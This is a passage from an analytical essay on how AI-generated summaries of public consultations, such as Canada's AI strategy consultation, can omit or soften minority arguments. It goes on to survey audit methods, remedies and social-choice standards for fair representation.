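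The random summaries have an advantage unrelated to how many views they represent. They are public responses to the same three questions, often written informally and in the first person. Official prose can make the same points and still be further from the responses because its style differs. A random summary may also contain more material, since each of its six texts is a complete response, while each official "text" is one sentence.

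Mahajan seems to have anticipated the problem of style. The paper's methods section describes a version of the official summary that a language model rewrote to remove stylistic differences, but the results section gives no figure for it. That figure would show how much of the 8 or 9 per cent gap remains after those differences are removed. Without it, the baseline can't establish that the official summary left out more of what people said.

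Mahajan acknowledges that six random quotations would not make a coherent policy document, but still treats them as a minimum that a good summary should exceed. This is fair only if the measure does not favor either kind of text.

### Who counts as excluded

Mahajan calls respondents "excluded" if their coverage score is more than one standard deviation below the average. This applied to 421 people on education (16.9 per cent) and 422 on trust (15.3 per cent).

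In any bell-shaped set of scores, about 15.9 per cent fall below that line. Here that would be 396 people on education and 437 on trust, close to what Mahajan found. If a better summary raised everyone's score by 0.2, the line would also rise by 0.2, and the same people would count as excluded. These percentages are not omission rates, because they depend on where the line is set. The education figure becomes 31.8 per cent with the line at half a standard deviation below average, and 1.6 per cent with the line at two.

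Looking at who scored low is more informative. Mahajan grouped the responses by their embeddings into nine clusters for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o-mini named each cluster based on ten typical responses.

| Cluster | Topic | Respondents | "Excluded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology implementation | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
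| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 304 | 34.5% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
| Building trust through education and regulation | Trust | 584 | 1.7% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
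| AI integration in education systems | Education | 357 | 0.3% |
| Workforce skills for digital economy | Education | 335 | 0.0% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0.0% |

The clusters of educational technology critics and AI opponents contain 22 per cent of the education respondents but 69 per cent of those Mahajan counts as excluded. On trust, the distrust and rejection clusters contain 19 per cent of respondents but 65 per cent of the excluded. The choice of cut-off can't explain why low scores are so common in these clusters.

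However, some concentration was likely whatever the summary contained, because the clusters and the coverage scores come from the same embeddings. People in one cluster will therefore tend to be either all close to a summary sentence or all far from one. Small clusters are also easy to miss. Only 7 per cent of trust respondents belong to the distrust cluster, so about 65 per cent of the random six-person summaries would include nobody from it. A better test would be whether this cluster scored lower under the official summary than under the random ones.

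Some groups of critics had low exclusion rates. Only 2 of the 304 people in the cluster "Scepticism towards AI in education" count as excluded. On the trust topic, at most 10 of the 415 people in a similar cluster, "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness", can be excluded, because the rates Mahajan gives for other clusters account for 412 of the topic's 422 exclusions.

The opposite happened to the cluster "Trust through transparency and regulation". Half its members count as excluded, yet the official section on trust opens with "Public trust in AI hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance." Either the cluster's name is misleading or the coverage score missed an obvious match.

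The audit also compares each response with only six sentences, although critics' views appear elsewhere in the report. A section on overall considerations says respondents were divided between optimism and scepticism, and critics warned of ethical, environmental and social harms. This fits the responses fairly well. BetaKit's keyword count found language about economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of entries and about harms in 34.6 per cent. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) reported that the results showed "a deep skepticism" of the technology, so at least some readers noticed the scepticism.

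The reasons for the scepticism are harder to find in the summary. According to Mahajan, people in the distrust cluster questioned whether technology companies can be held accountable. The summary's six sentences on trust mention scepticism but link it to a demand for strict regulation, which people who expect regulation to fail may not share. The critics of educational technology worried about companies exploiting data and gaining control over the tools schools use, but none of the six sentences on education mentions either concern. These omissions are better evidence against the summary than the 88 per cent figure, because anyone can confirm them by reading the summary.

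### Brevity, unusual content and tone

Before ISED published its summary, Scassa warned that AI might treat formal industry submissions differently from passionate ones by people worried about their jobs. Karadeglija (2025), in *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*, quotes her as saying that a summary could miss points "depending on how people have expressed themselves". Mahajan tested a similar idea by estimating how four features of a response affected its coverage score, after adjusting for other features of the text.

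| Feature of the response | Effect on education score | Effect on trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Among the shortest fifth | −0.039 | −0.037 |
| Among the 40% furthest from the centre of a cluster | −0.010 | −0.006 |
| More assertive than the median | +0.023 | +0.025 |
| More hedged than the median | +0.003 | +0.014 |

The standard deviation of the coverage scores is about 0.12, so being short lowers a response's score by roughly a third of a standard deviation. In a separate analysis, unusual content seemed to matter most. Moving one standard deviation further from the centre of a cluster lowered the score by 0.083 on education and 0.070 on trust.

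The figures in the table are hard to interpret as causal effects. To isolate the effect of brevity, the method should compare short and long responses that are alike in other ways. But it also adjusts for word count, so it would have to compare short responses with long ones of the same length. The same problem affects the other three features. Mahajan recommends reading the estimates as structural rather than strictly causal, but gives a different reason, that people's education and expertise may affect both how they write and how well the summary covers them.

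The result for unusual content also follows partly from how it was measured, because a response far from the centre of every cluster will often be far from the summary sentences too, whoever wrote the summary. DeliberationBank's outliers also had lower scores, but that comparison relied on a judge model that may have undervalued unusual opinions.

Assertive responses may score higher because they share words with official documents. Mahajan's software measured assertiveness by looking for words such as "must", "essential" and "critical". If it matched single words, it would have counted a response that recommended teaching "critical thinking" as more assertive. The official education summary also recommends critical thinking. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was about as large for trust.

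Mahajan found that people who scored low on one topic tended to score low on the other. Of the 2,392 people who answered both, 154 count as excluded on both, whereas chance would produce about 54. Mahajan thinks this is a sign that some people's writing makes them "structurally invisible" to AI summaries. But someone who rejects AI will probably say so in both answers, so the overlap could reflect opinions as much as style. The overlap also means that the two topics don't provide independent confirmation, since 96 per cent of the education respondents are also in the trust data.

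### The concept check

Mahajan also looked for individual concepts. Software extracted key phrases from the responses (2,272 for education and 2,265 for trust) and 30 phrases from each official summary. It counted a match when the same words, reduced to their stems, appeared in both lists.

| Measure | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summary phrases found among respondents' phrases (precision) | 76.7% | 83.3% |
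| Respondents' phrases found in the summary (recall) | 13.2% | 18.2% |

Mahajan concludes that the education summary omits more than 86 per cent of the concepts people raised. The software extracted 30 phrases from the summary and 2,272 from the responses. If each summary phrase could match only one response phrase, the summary could match at most 1.3 per cent of them. The reported figure is 13.2 per cent, or about 300 phrases, so the software must have allowed one summary phrase to match many response phrases. The result depends heavily on that rule and on how many phrases the software extracted. Many of the 2,272 phrases are also likely to be different wordings of the same idea.

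An honest six-sentence summary should have high precision and low recall, because it has no room for most of what thousands of people wrote. The paper, however, argues that this pattern is "inconsistent with good-faith compression".

A smaller analysis gives more direct evidence of softening. GPT-4o-mini classified 15 of the 20 matched concepts on each topic as having kept their force. It classified the other five education concepts as softened. Of the other five trust concepts, it classified four as softened and one as more abstract. The softening mostly affected language about urgency, opposition and risk. Geist found a similar pattern in the treatment of the experts' reports.

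GPT-4o-mini also compared each education sentence with the ten most similar responses. It classified four of the six sentences as softening people's views, one as matching them and one as reversing them. The sentence classified as a reversal said that respondents emphasised critical thinking and related skills "over narrow technical training", but the closest responses came from people who wanted the humanities to replace AI training. That seems more like softening than a reversal. On trust, the results differed too often between repeated runs for Mahajan to rely on them.

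### Robustness checks and the missing human comparison

Mahajan's main reply to doubts about the method is a set of robustness checks, which answer the objection that the cluster pattern comes from one embedding model or an arbitrary cut-off. The same clusters were worst represented with two other embedding models. The order of the clusters stayed the same when Mahajan moved the exclusion line anywhere between half and two standard deviations below average, and the pattern held with slightly more or fewer clusters.

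Results for individuals are less stable. The other models agreed with the original one about whether a person was excluded in 86 to 91 per cent of cases, but chance alone would produce about 73 per cent agreement because each model excludes only a minority of people. If each model excludes about 16 per cent of people, only about 57 to 72 per cent of those excluded by one would also be excluded by another.

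These checks don't remove the advantage that respondents' own texts have in the random baseline, because style may affect all three embedding models in the same way. They also can't establish that AI caused the gaps. Mahajan attributes the results to "a structural property of neural summarization", but the study has no human-written summary for comparison. Staff reviewed the models' work, and ISED allowed only six sentences per topic, so officials who read every response and wrote the summary themselves might have scored no better.

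To separate these causes, ISED could release the models' unedited drafts, and a tester could score those drafts alongside six-sentence summaries written by people. A tester could also read the 170 low-scoring responses in the distrust cluster, list their arguments and look for each one in the full report. Reading the responses at two minutes each would take under six hours.

### The audit tool

Mahajan released the method as an open-source tool called the Co-creation Provenance Lab. An official uploads the responses and a draft summary, and the tool shows which groups score low and which concepts are missing. The official can then revise the draft and see whether the scores improve. The tool can also produce certificates for publication and pages where people can check whether the summary represented them.

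Officials could use the low scores to find responses that a summary may have missed. Using the scores as a target is riskier, because an official could raise coverage by copying respondents' phrasing without adding any arguments. The answers on the pages for individuals are also less certain than they appear, since a different embedding model would often change them for people with low scores.

ISED has since run another consultation, on AI transparency, which closed in September 2026. ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) told participants that the department might again use AI to process their responses, depending on how many it received.

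## Reducing the loss and deciding whether to accept a summary

Officials can use Mahajan's audit tool to improve a finished draft, but by then an argument may be missing from all the material the drafters are using. The more useful remedies start earlier, when the AI first processes the submissions. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies, mostly on debates and product reviews.

### Extracting arguments before merging

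If a model lists the arguments in each submission separately, it doesn't have to leave out the fire service's points to make room for those in thousands of other submissions. The model starts merging arguments only after the full list is complete, so a tester can compare every later version with that list.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested a version of this on 50 European Parliament debates. Five models summarised each debate both in one pass and in stages. In the version with the most stages, the model first recorded the issues, positions, arguments and proposals in each speech. It then summarised each category across all the speeches and combined these summaries. Another model extracted what the final summary attributed to each speaker, and software scored this by comparing it with the original speech.

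The scores below follow from the regression coefficients in the study. Higher scores mean the summary represented the speaker more accurately.

| Model | First speaker, one pass | First speaker, in stages | Middle speaker, one pass | Middle speaker, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
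| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Working in stages helped middle speakers with every model, but with GPT-5 and the two Claude models, part of that gain came from the first speakers. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the bias. Merging the speech summaries without the intermediate stage made the two small models (Phi-4 and Gemma 3) favour late speakers even more. The debates averaged only 25 speeches, so the study can't show how well the method would work on 5,000 submissions.

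Extraction can also lose arguments. Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025), in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, tested CommentNEPA, a tool that lists the concerns in each letter and supports them with quotes. They ran it on 1,616 letters about four US environmental reviews and compared the sentences it quoted with those experts had earlier marked as substantive. Experts had marked 73.7 per cent of the sentences it quoted, but it quoted only 23.1 per cent of the sentences they had marked. The tool missed more in longer letters.

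Part of that gap arises because the tool looked for the best quotes while some experts marked whole passages. A second comparison depends less on quote length. When experts had assigned part of a letter to a category of concern, CommentNEPA assigned something from the same letter to that category only half the time. Raab and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the tool loses critical information, especially in long documents. Until then, it seems sensible to split long submissions into sections and have a person read the most technical ones.

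### Keeping the "other" category and the long list of themes

An open category lets the model record arguments that nobody expected. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used one to analyse 4,322 submissions about the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. They gave GPT-5 nano seven topics and told it to create a new label when none of them fitted. Of the 15,368 items it extracted, 11.4 per cent fell outside the seven topics. These included concerns about age verification and about payment companies censoring what people can buy.

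An open category requires a lot of tidying up. Those roughly 1,750 items had 1,458 different labels, including "Payment Processor Censorship", "Payment Processor Gatekeeping" and "Payment Processor Pressure". Software and a manual review reduced the labels to 224. Anyone can inspect the lists from before and after this merging, which is a useful safeguard. The researchers have not yet evaluated the quality of the extracted topics, so their results show what an open category adds but not what the model still missed.

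The long list of themes is worth keeping even after staff have agreed on a shorter one. The model in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* produced 10 themes where human analysts produced 19, possibly because it fitted each new label into a growing set, so that early themes absorbed later material. Keeping the long list takes almost no effort, and the Scottish reviewers found most of their missing themes in Consult's long list.

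### Shuffling the submissions and combining several runs

Shuffling the submissions before each run prevents the same ones from always being in a bad position. In the gas main example, the argument appeared in the summary in 65 per cent of runs when it was near either end of the input and 40 per cent when it was in the middle. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three runs in a fixed order would include it is 96 per cent near the ends and 78 per cent in the middle. With shuffling, the chance is about 88 per cent wherever the submission started.

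No published study appears to have measured how many arguments this saves in a consultation. The case for it rests on evidence of position bias, such as Ma's finding that summaries most closely resembled the first of three articles.

Repeated runs of one model can't recover an argument that it always misses, but a different model may find it. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) found that 60 to 70 per cent of themes overlapped between models. The paper suggests keeping only the themes that several models agree on. That makes sense for finding well-supported themes, but a search for rare arguments should keep every argument that any run found.

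Taking the union also collects every run's mistakes. If each of three runs adds five arguments that nobody made, staff may have 15 false entries to remove. This is manageable if each entry comes with a quote, because checking 15 quotes at two minutes each takes half an hour.

### A separate list of rare arguments

A short summary can't include every argument, but an annex can list the ones it leaves out. Describing 240 omitted arguments in 25 words each would take 6,000 words, which is longer than many summaries but short enough for an official to read in under an hour. The decisive arguments still belong in the main text, because busy officials may never open the annex.

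Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest in ETHOS that software could group the material a summary left out and show it to the official. Many groups would be irrelevant, such as variations on "Dear Sir or Madam", but one might reveal a problem affecting carers that the model had missed. They also consider having a model summarise the omitted material, but warn that this second summary could sound confident and be wrong. Grouping could miss a single letter about a deed, because one letter doesn't form a group. A plain list of the omitted material avoids both problems. None of these options seems to have been tested on a real consultation.

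### Choosing submissions that match the spread of opinion

Some tools search a collection for the texts most relevant to a question, and a model writes an answer using only those. The search may return texts that mostly express the majority view. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, describe a way to correct this, which they tested on about 35,000 hotel reviews, car reviews and posts by Amazon sellers. In outline, WARP works as follows:

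1. A model labels how positive or negative each text is about a topic, on a seven-point scale from −30 to +30.
2. Software calculates the share of texts at each point, which becomes the target.
3. A search finds 200 candidate texts. If one side of opinion is under-represented, WARP can search again for more of it.
4. WARP selects 20 texts whose spread of opinion is as close as possible to the target.

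The Wasserstein distance again measures closeness, here as the average distance that opinions would have to move along the scale to match the target. Suppose 90 per cent of submissions strongly oppose the council's plan (−30) and 10 per cent strongly support it (+30). If all 20 selected submissions strongly oppose it, a tenth of them would have to move 60 points, so the distance is 6. If 18 strongly oppose it and two strongly support it, the distance is zero.

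The table shows the distance for 20 selected texts, using the version of WARP suited to each collection.

| Collection | Ordinary search | WARP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon seller forums | 10.33 | 5.86 | 43% |
| Yelp hotel reviews | 13.60 | 2.76 | 80% |
| Car reviews | 13.33 | 4.14 | 69% |

Searching again for missing opinions raised the reduction in loss on hotel reviews to 89 per cent. But just discarding reviews about other topics achieved a 46 per cent reduction, so better filtering accounted for much of the gain on that collection.

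Five judge models then compared answers that were each based on five texts. They judged WARP's answers fairer than those from ordinary search in 51 of 156 comparisons and less fair in 8, with 97 ties. WARP won 86 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties but only a third of the total.

The results also depended on how fairness was defined. When the judges rewarded answers for reflecting how common each view was, WARP beat ordinary search 34 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for a rival method that selects texts with varied sentiment. When they rewarded answers for covering more viewpoints, the figures were 38 and 35 per cent. WARP's advantage over the rival method is therefore mainly in representing views in proportion to how common they are.

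WARP would do little to keep the deed in the summary, because it would treat the two letters that mention the deed like any other strong opposition. If WARP chose 18 of 4,500 strong opponents and its search did not favour those letters, the chance of including at least one of them would be about 0.8 per cent. The tests don't cover rare opinions either, because Thakur and colleagues chose topics on which the minority sentiment made up at least 10 per cent.

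### Linking sentences to submissions and asking participants

Links from each summary sentence to the passages it is based on let readers check whether the sentence is true. Bertaglia and colleagues required a word-for-word quote for every topic, and 99.1 per cent of the 20,951 quotes matched the source. This match rate is good evidence of precision but doesn't measure recall.

To find omissions, staff need to list the arguments that no summary sentence links to. Listing unlinked submissions isn't enough, because a letter that mentions traffic and the deed would count as linked even if the summary covered only the traffic. The list should also include text the model never read. Bertaglia and colleagues' software skipped paragraphs that looked like noise but kept a record of them. The researchers advise checking a sample because the software handled tables and short recommendations badly.

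Participants can check whether a summary includes their own argument without reading anyone else's submission. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes that in each round, each participant can challenge up to three clauses that misrepresent them, with more challenges for people from under-represented groups. But a participant whose argument was omitted has no clause to challenge. The paper also suggests that a veto should need support from, for example, 20 per cent of active participants. In its example, 12 of 200 participants want better disability access, so they would need 28 more people to support a veto.

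Staff could instead ask people whether the summary or its annex contains their argument, and check every claimed omission. This would take time, and campaigns could flood them with complaints. It is also unclear how many people would reply or how reliably they would notice an omission.

### Setting thresholds in advance

Officials should decide what counts as an acceptable summary before they see any scores, because someone who already has a summary with 84 per cent coverage may find that 80 per cent seems a reasonable minimum. No study establishes the right thresholds. The following are illustrative:

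| Kind of argument | Requirement | If the summary fails |
|---|---|---|
| Common (made by at least 1% of submissions) | The summary expresses at least 95% of them | Revise the draft |
| Rare (made by fewer than 1%) | The summary or annex expresses at least 90% of them | Find the stage that lost them and rerun it |
| Decisive (however few people make it) | The main text expresses every one with its reason, and a person has confirmed this | Do not use the summary until staff have fixed it |

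When a score is an estimate, the lower end of its confidence interval should meet the threshold. For example, showing that a summary keeps at least 90 per cent of planted rare arguments means planting about 30 and losing none.

If staff repair a failed summary by adding only the arguments the tester found missing, it will pass the same test the second time, even though it still omits arguments that are not in the inventory. The tester should therefore rerun the tool with new planted arguments.

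### The elusion test

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search large collections of documents for evidence. In a US patent case about neck-worn cooling fans, the two sides disagreed over whether one of them had handed over all its relevant emails. A court order required an elusion test, which the law firm Sidley describes as reviewing a random sample of the "null set". The null set consists of the documents that matched no search term or that reviewers had judged irrelevant.

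In a consultation, the null set is the submissions that the tool marked as adding no new argument. It includes those from which the tool extracted nothing, which may be few enough to read in full. The Digital Fairness Act consultation had only about 135 such submissions.

Suppose the tool marks almost all of the 5,000 pool submissions as adding nothing. Experts read 300 of them at random, which takes ten hours at two minutes each, and find no new argument. By the same calculation as for planted arguments, up to 1 per cent of the null set could still contain one:

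3 ÷ 300 = 1 per cent, or about 50 of 5,000 submissions

This assumes the experts recognise every new argument they read. If they recognise only 80 per cent, the limit rises to 1.25 per cent, or about 62 submissions. If they find one new argument in the 300, the best estimate is that about 17 submissions contain one and the limit is about 79, so they have good reason to look for more.

A tool can have a low rate of missed submissions in the null set and still miss much of what it should have found. Suppose it correctly flags 50 submissions with new arguments and leaves another 50 in a null set of 5,000. It has found only half of them, even though 99 per cent of the null set contains nothing new. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns lawyers that an elusion sample alone is inadequate and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have classified. For a consultation,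 that means checking some of the flagged submissions as well.

The test is weakest for a decisive argument that only one person makes. A random sample of 300 of the 5,000 submissions has a 6 per cent chance of including that person's. For a 95 per cent chance, the experts would have to read 4,750, so sampling would save them little reading. A random sample can put an upper limit on how common missed arguments are, but it can't rule out that the summary missed a decisive submission.

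### Reading the unusual submissions

Experts should therefore also read the submissions most likely to contain something unexpected. These include long technical attachments, scanned documents, letters from bodies with legal or operational knowledge, and texts whose embeddings are far from all the others. Submissions that different models label differently are also worth reading, given the disagreements Najera and colleagues found.

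Testers can use planted arguments to measure how well this selection works. If experts plan to read the 200 most unusual submissions, the tester can count how many of the planted decisive arguments appear in them. A random 200 would include 4 per cent of those arguments on average. A selection that includes half of them is far better than chance, but the experts would still miss the other half.

It is safer to decide in advance how many submissions to read than to stop when new arguments seem to run out. *Big Meaning* (2025) compared randomly chosen documents with documents chosen by AI and found no sign in either set that new codes, or labels for points in the text, were running out, although the number of broader themes did level off. An expert who stops when no new themes appear could therefore miss many specific arguments.

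The results of this reading should stay separate from those of the elusion test. The experts chose these submissions because they were unusual, so the share with new arguments is a poor estimate of the share among the rest.

### What a published summary should disclose

The order in the cooling fan case required the company, Deal Genius, to disclose the size of the null set, the size of the sample and the number of relevant documents in it, according to the court's decision on FindLaw. Agencies could publish the same three figures. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that AI-assisted listening should also preserve disagreement, be traceable to the evidence and let the people it represents challenge the result. A summary that follows this advice would disclose:

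- how many submissions arrived, and how many the agency excluded or could not read, with reasons
- which models and instructions the agency used, and where staff changed the output
- how many arguments the inventory contains, who compiled it, and how many it may lack
- coverage of common, rare and decisive arguments, with the thresholds set in advance and the judge model's error rates
- the size of the null set, how many submissions experts read at random, how many contained a new argument, and the highest rate still possible
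- how experts chose the unusual submissions they read, and what they found
- where to find the arguments left out of the summary, and how to report one that is missing from that list

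## What omissions do to the combining of preferences

A summary works partly as a voting rule when officials decide from it, because it determines whose views reach them and with how much weight. Suppose 5,000 people write to the council about a plan to replace the swimming pool with flats. Of these, 4,497 want to keep the pool because they use it, 500 want the flats because the town needs homes, and three point out that the deed forbids housing. The council will read a 1,000-word summary, so somebody has to decide how many words each view gets.

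### Three standards for dividing the space

One standard is proportional space, which gives each view a share of the text equal to the share of participants who hold it. Another gives each distinct viewpoint equal space, however many people hold it.

| View | People | Proportional space | Equal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pool, because people use it | 4,497 | 899 words | 333 words |
| Build the flats, because the town needs homes | 500 | 100 words | 333 words |
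| The deed forbids housing | 3 | 0.6 words | 333 words |

The third standard, merit, gives an argument space according to how much it should affect the decision. The deed would probably come first, with enough detail for a lawyer to check it. This standard best fits the courts' interest, described earlier, in whether officials dealt with an argument.

Giving each view space in proportion to its support leaves out the deed, but giving each view equal space also has a serious fault. Supporters of the flats get a third of the text, so a councillor could easily think the town was closely divided. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, use a similar example, in which nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. They say that giving the two opinions equal space can be seen as "highly misleading". Stating how many people hold each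 view would fix much of this, though readers may still remember the amount of space better than the numbers.

Allocating space proportionally can also make a summary repetitive. In a summary of ten items, nine should represent the people who want to keep the pool, and several of those may make the same point. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes this problem and proposes a rule for selecting varied opinions while keeping the representation balanced.

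Merit needs somebody to judge it, while the other two standards don't, or at least not as openly. It also works badly when people differ only in their preferences. A lawyer can say whether a deed blocks the flats, but no expert can say whether the town should care more about swimming or cheaper homes.

### Justified representation

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision, defines proportionality precisely. Choosing ten statements to represent 5,000 people is like electing a committee of ten. If *n* people share *k* places, a group of *n/k* people is large enough to deserve a place. A condition called justified representation requires that every group of that size with similar preferences has at least some representation.

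With 5,000 people and ten items, *n/k* is 500. The supporters of the flats just qualify, but the three people who mention the deed do not, so a summary could satisfy the rule and leave the deed out. The list would need 1,667 items to guarantee a place to any like-minded group of three.

The rule sets a minimum, so a summary may still include the deed, but that minimum is low. The rule covers the 500 people only if they agree on something specific enough for one item to represent them all, so it doesn't cover 500 people with 500 different objections. Even when a group qualifies, a summary meets the rule if it includes an item that suits just one of the 500.

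Justified representation also doesn't require proportional space. In the example of nine people against one, a slate with one statement for each side would pass. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, matches every item to an equal number of people. Boehmer and colleagues extend it to statements of different lengths, with a limit on the total number of words. Under this rule, each word in the pool consultation's summary would need the support of five people. A 20-word sentence about the deed would need 100 supporters, but it has only three.

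### The first AI-written collective statements

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, introduced the balanced version for statements that a language model writes. Earlier systems could choose only among statements that participants had submitted, whereas a model can write one that several people would accept but nobody proposed. The method works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes a statement that some group of *n/k* people should all rate highly, judging by what each of them has written.
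2. The process assigns the statement to that group and sets those people aside.
3. It repeats this with everyone who remains until the slate is full.

Fish and colleagues proved that this method gives balanced justified representation if the model predicts people's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. No model does, so they also tested the method. They asked 100 US residents for their opinions on abortion policy, reduced the answers to five statements, and matched the statements to equal-sized groups in a new sample of 100 people. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented.

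That is a good result for five statements, but the formal guarantee covered only groups of 20 or more. Participants also rated how well a statement captured their view, and someone could give a high rating to a statement that shares their conclusion but omits one of their reasons. Fish and colleagues deliberately treat each statement as a whole viewpoint, arguing that if several statements could each partly represent a person, the slate would fill with vague, inoffensive ones.

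Boehmer and colleagues later showed that the guarantee weakens gradually when the model makes mistakes, so that a group must be larger, or much more dissatisfied, before it has a valid complaint. If errors raised the required size by half, for example, the pool consultation would guarantee an item only to groups of 750 or more. Their system, which uses GPT-4o, represented people better than four simpler methods in tests on drug reviews and proposals for improving a city.

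The Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind, searches for one statement that a whole group will accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each person wrote an opinion in private. One model drafted many candidate statements and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system then ran a simulated election with the predicted rankings, giving every participant an equal vote. Participants criticised the winning statement, and the machine revised it.

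Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Outside raters saw no significant difference in how well the two included the minority view.

Tessler and colleagues also used embeddings to place the opinions and statements on a line between agreement and disagreement, and from this estimated how much weight each side received. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism moved the text towards the minority.

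This tendency has been measured, but it is not guaranteed. It also concerns which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could lean towards the pool's defenders without mentioning the deed. One dissenter in a group of five is also a much larger share (20 per cent) than three people in 5,000 (0.06 per cent).

The simulated election can't restore an argument that every candidate statement omits. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay on the system, says the machine had no special mechanism for producing a representative range of candidates. The essay warns that seeking approval from very large groups could produce short, bland statements, and suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and merging the results in two more rounds. It would help that people could inspect the statement at every level, but a point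 that one person raises would still have to survive three rounds, with the risks of repeated merging described earlier.

The critique round seems more useful for rare arguments. Someone whose point is missing can say so before the statement is final, which people who reply to a consultation can rarely do.

### An audit of questions for expert panels

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) turned justified representation into a score for finished lists. The study covered 12 sessions from online events in which members of the public discussed democratic reform or AI. Participants proposed questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator chose the 7 to 11 that there was time to ask in each session.

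Software scores a list by looking for the largest group of people who would all be better served by some other question a participant proposed than by anything on the list. It divides the size of that group by *n/k*. Lower scores are better, and a score above 1 means that a group large enough to deserve a question did not get one.

One session had 57 participants and eight questions, so a group of about seven deserved a question. The largest group that the moderator's list neglected had six people, which gives a score of 0.84. In another session, with 293 participants, 27 people were enough to deserve a question, but the moderator's list neglected a group of about 60, which gives a score of 2.23.

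The table shows averages over the 12 sessions. For the random and ordinary GPT-4o lists, each session's score is itself an average over 100 lists.

| How the list was chosen | Average score | Sessions scoring above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of participants' questions | 1.25 | 12 |
| Moderator's choice | 1.10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, an ordinary list | 0.82 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, the best of 100 lists | 0.44 | 0 |
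| Software that searches participants' questions for the best score | 0.37 | 0 |

GPT-4o's lists of questions usually represented participants better than the moderators' lists did, although its ordinary lists scored worse in two sessions. Generating 100 lists and keeping the best improved the results greatly, and the best list matched or beat the best selection of participants' own questions in half the sessions. An agency could also generate many summaries and keep the best, since extra drafts cost little.

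The comparison is somewhat unfair to the moderators, who may have chosen questions because the experts could answer them well. The score also depends on the assumption that a participant values a question according to its embedding similarity to the one they proposed. De and colleagues could not check this with the participants. They found that lists optimised with one embedding model still scored below 1 with two others, but all three models could share the usual weaknesses of embedding similarity.

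The score is a poor measure of whether a summary omits rare arguments, even if the embeddings are accurate. In a consultation with 5,000 people and ten items, a summary that neglected three people would score 0.006, which looks close to perfect. And because the score depends only on the largest neglected group, those three would not affect it if the summary also neglected a group of 40.

*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes a finer check that calculates a share of representation for each statement. In a test on a ten-statement summary, the statements with low shares were mostly ones that the summary represented poorly. The summary came from an older technique, not a language model, but the check could be run on any selection of statements.

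### Counting factions equally

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses a measure closer to the equal-space standard. It divides people into factions and counts a faction as covered if its members rate a statement at least 3.75 out of 5 on average. Coverage is the share of factions covered. In the paper's example, 13 people form factions of five, four, two and two, and a statement covers the two largest. Coverage is 50 per cent, although those factions contain 69 per cent of the people.

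The study applied this to disagreements within six Swiss political parties. It used records from 2003 to 2023 to build AI agents representing 138 members of parliament, and grouped the agents into factions by how the members had voted. On 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote, another model wrote a statement for each party, and the agents commented on it over five rounds. Gudiño-Rosero compared the coverage of these statements with the coverage of the parties' own press releases.

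The table shows how often the AI statement clearly covered more factions. The second column gives the same comparison using ratings based on the members' speeches about the proposal.

| Party | Ratings from past records | Ratings from speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
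| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

The AI statements did better in 47 of 62 comparisons, even though they were limited to 200 tokens and the press releases were not. But the agents that rated the statements had also suggested the revisions, an advantage the press releases lacked. Parties also write press releases partly to look united. The agents were also imperfect substitutes for real politicians, since their ratings of press releases correlated at 0.68 with the speech-based ratings for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party.

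Gudiño-Rosero points out that a statement can satisfy every faction by blending their concerns into one voice, which hides the disagreement that voters need to see. A summary of public opinion can therefore have high coverage without letting a reader tell who disagrees with whom, or why.

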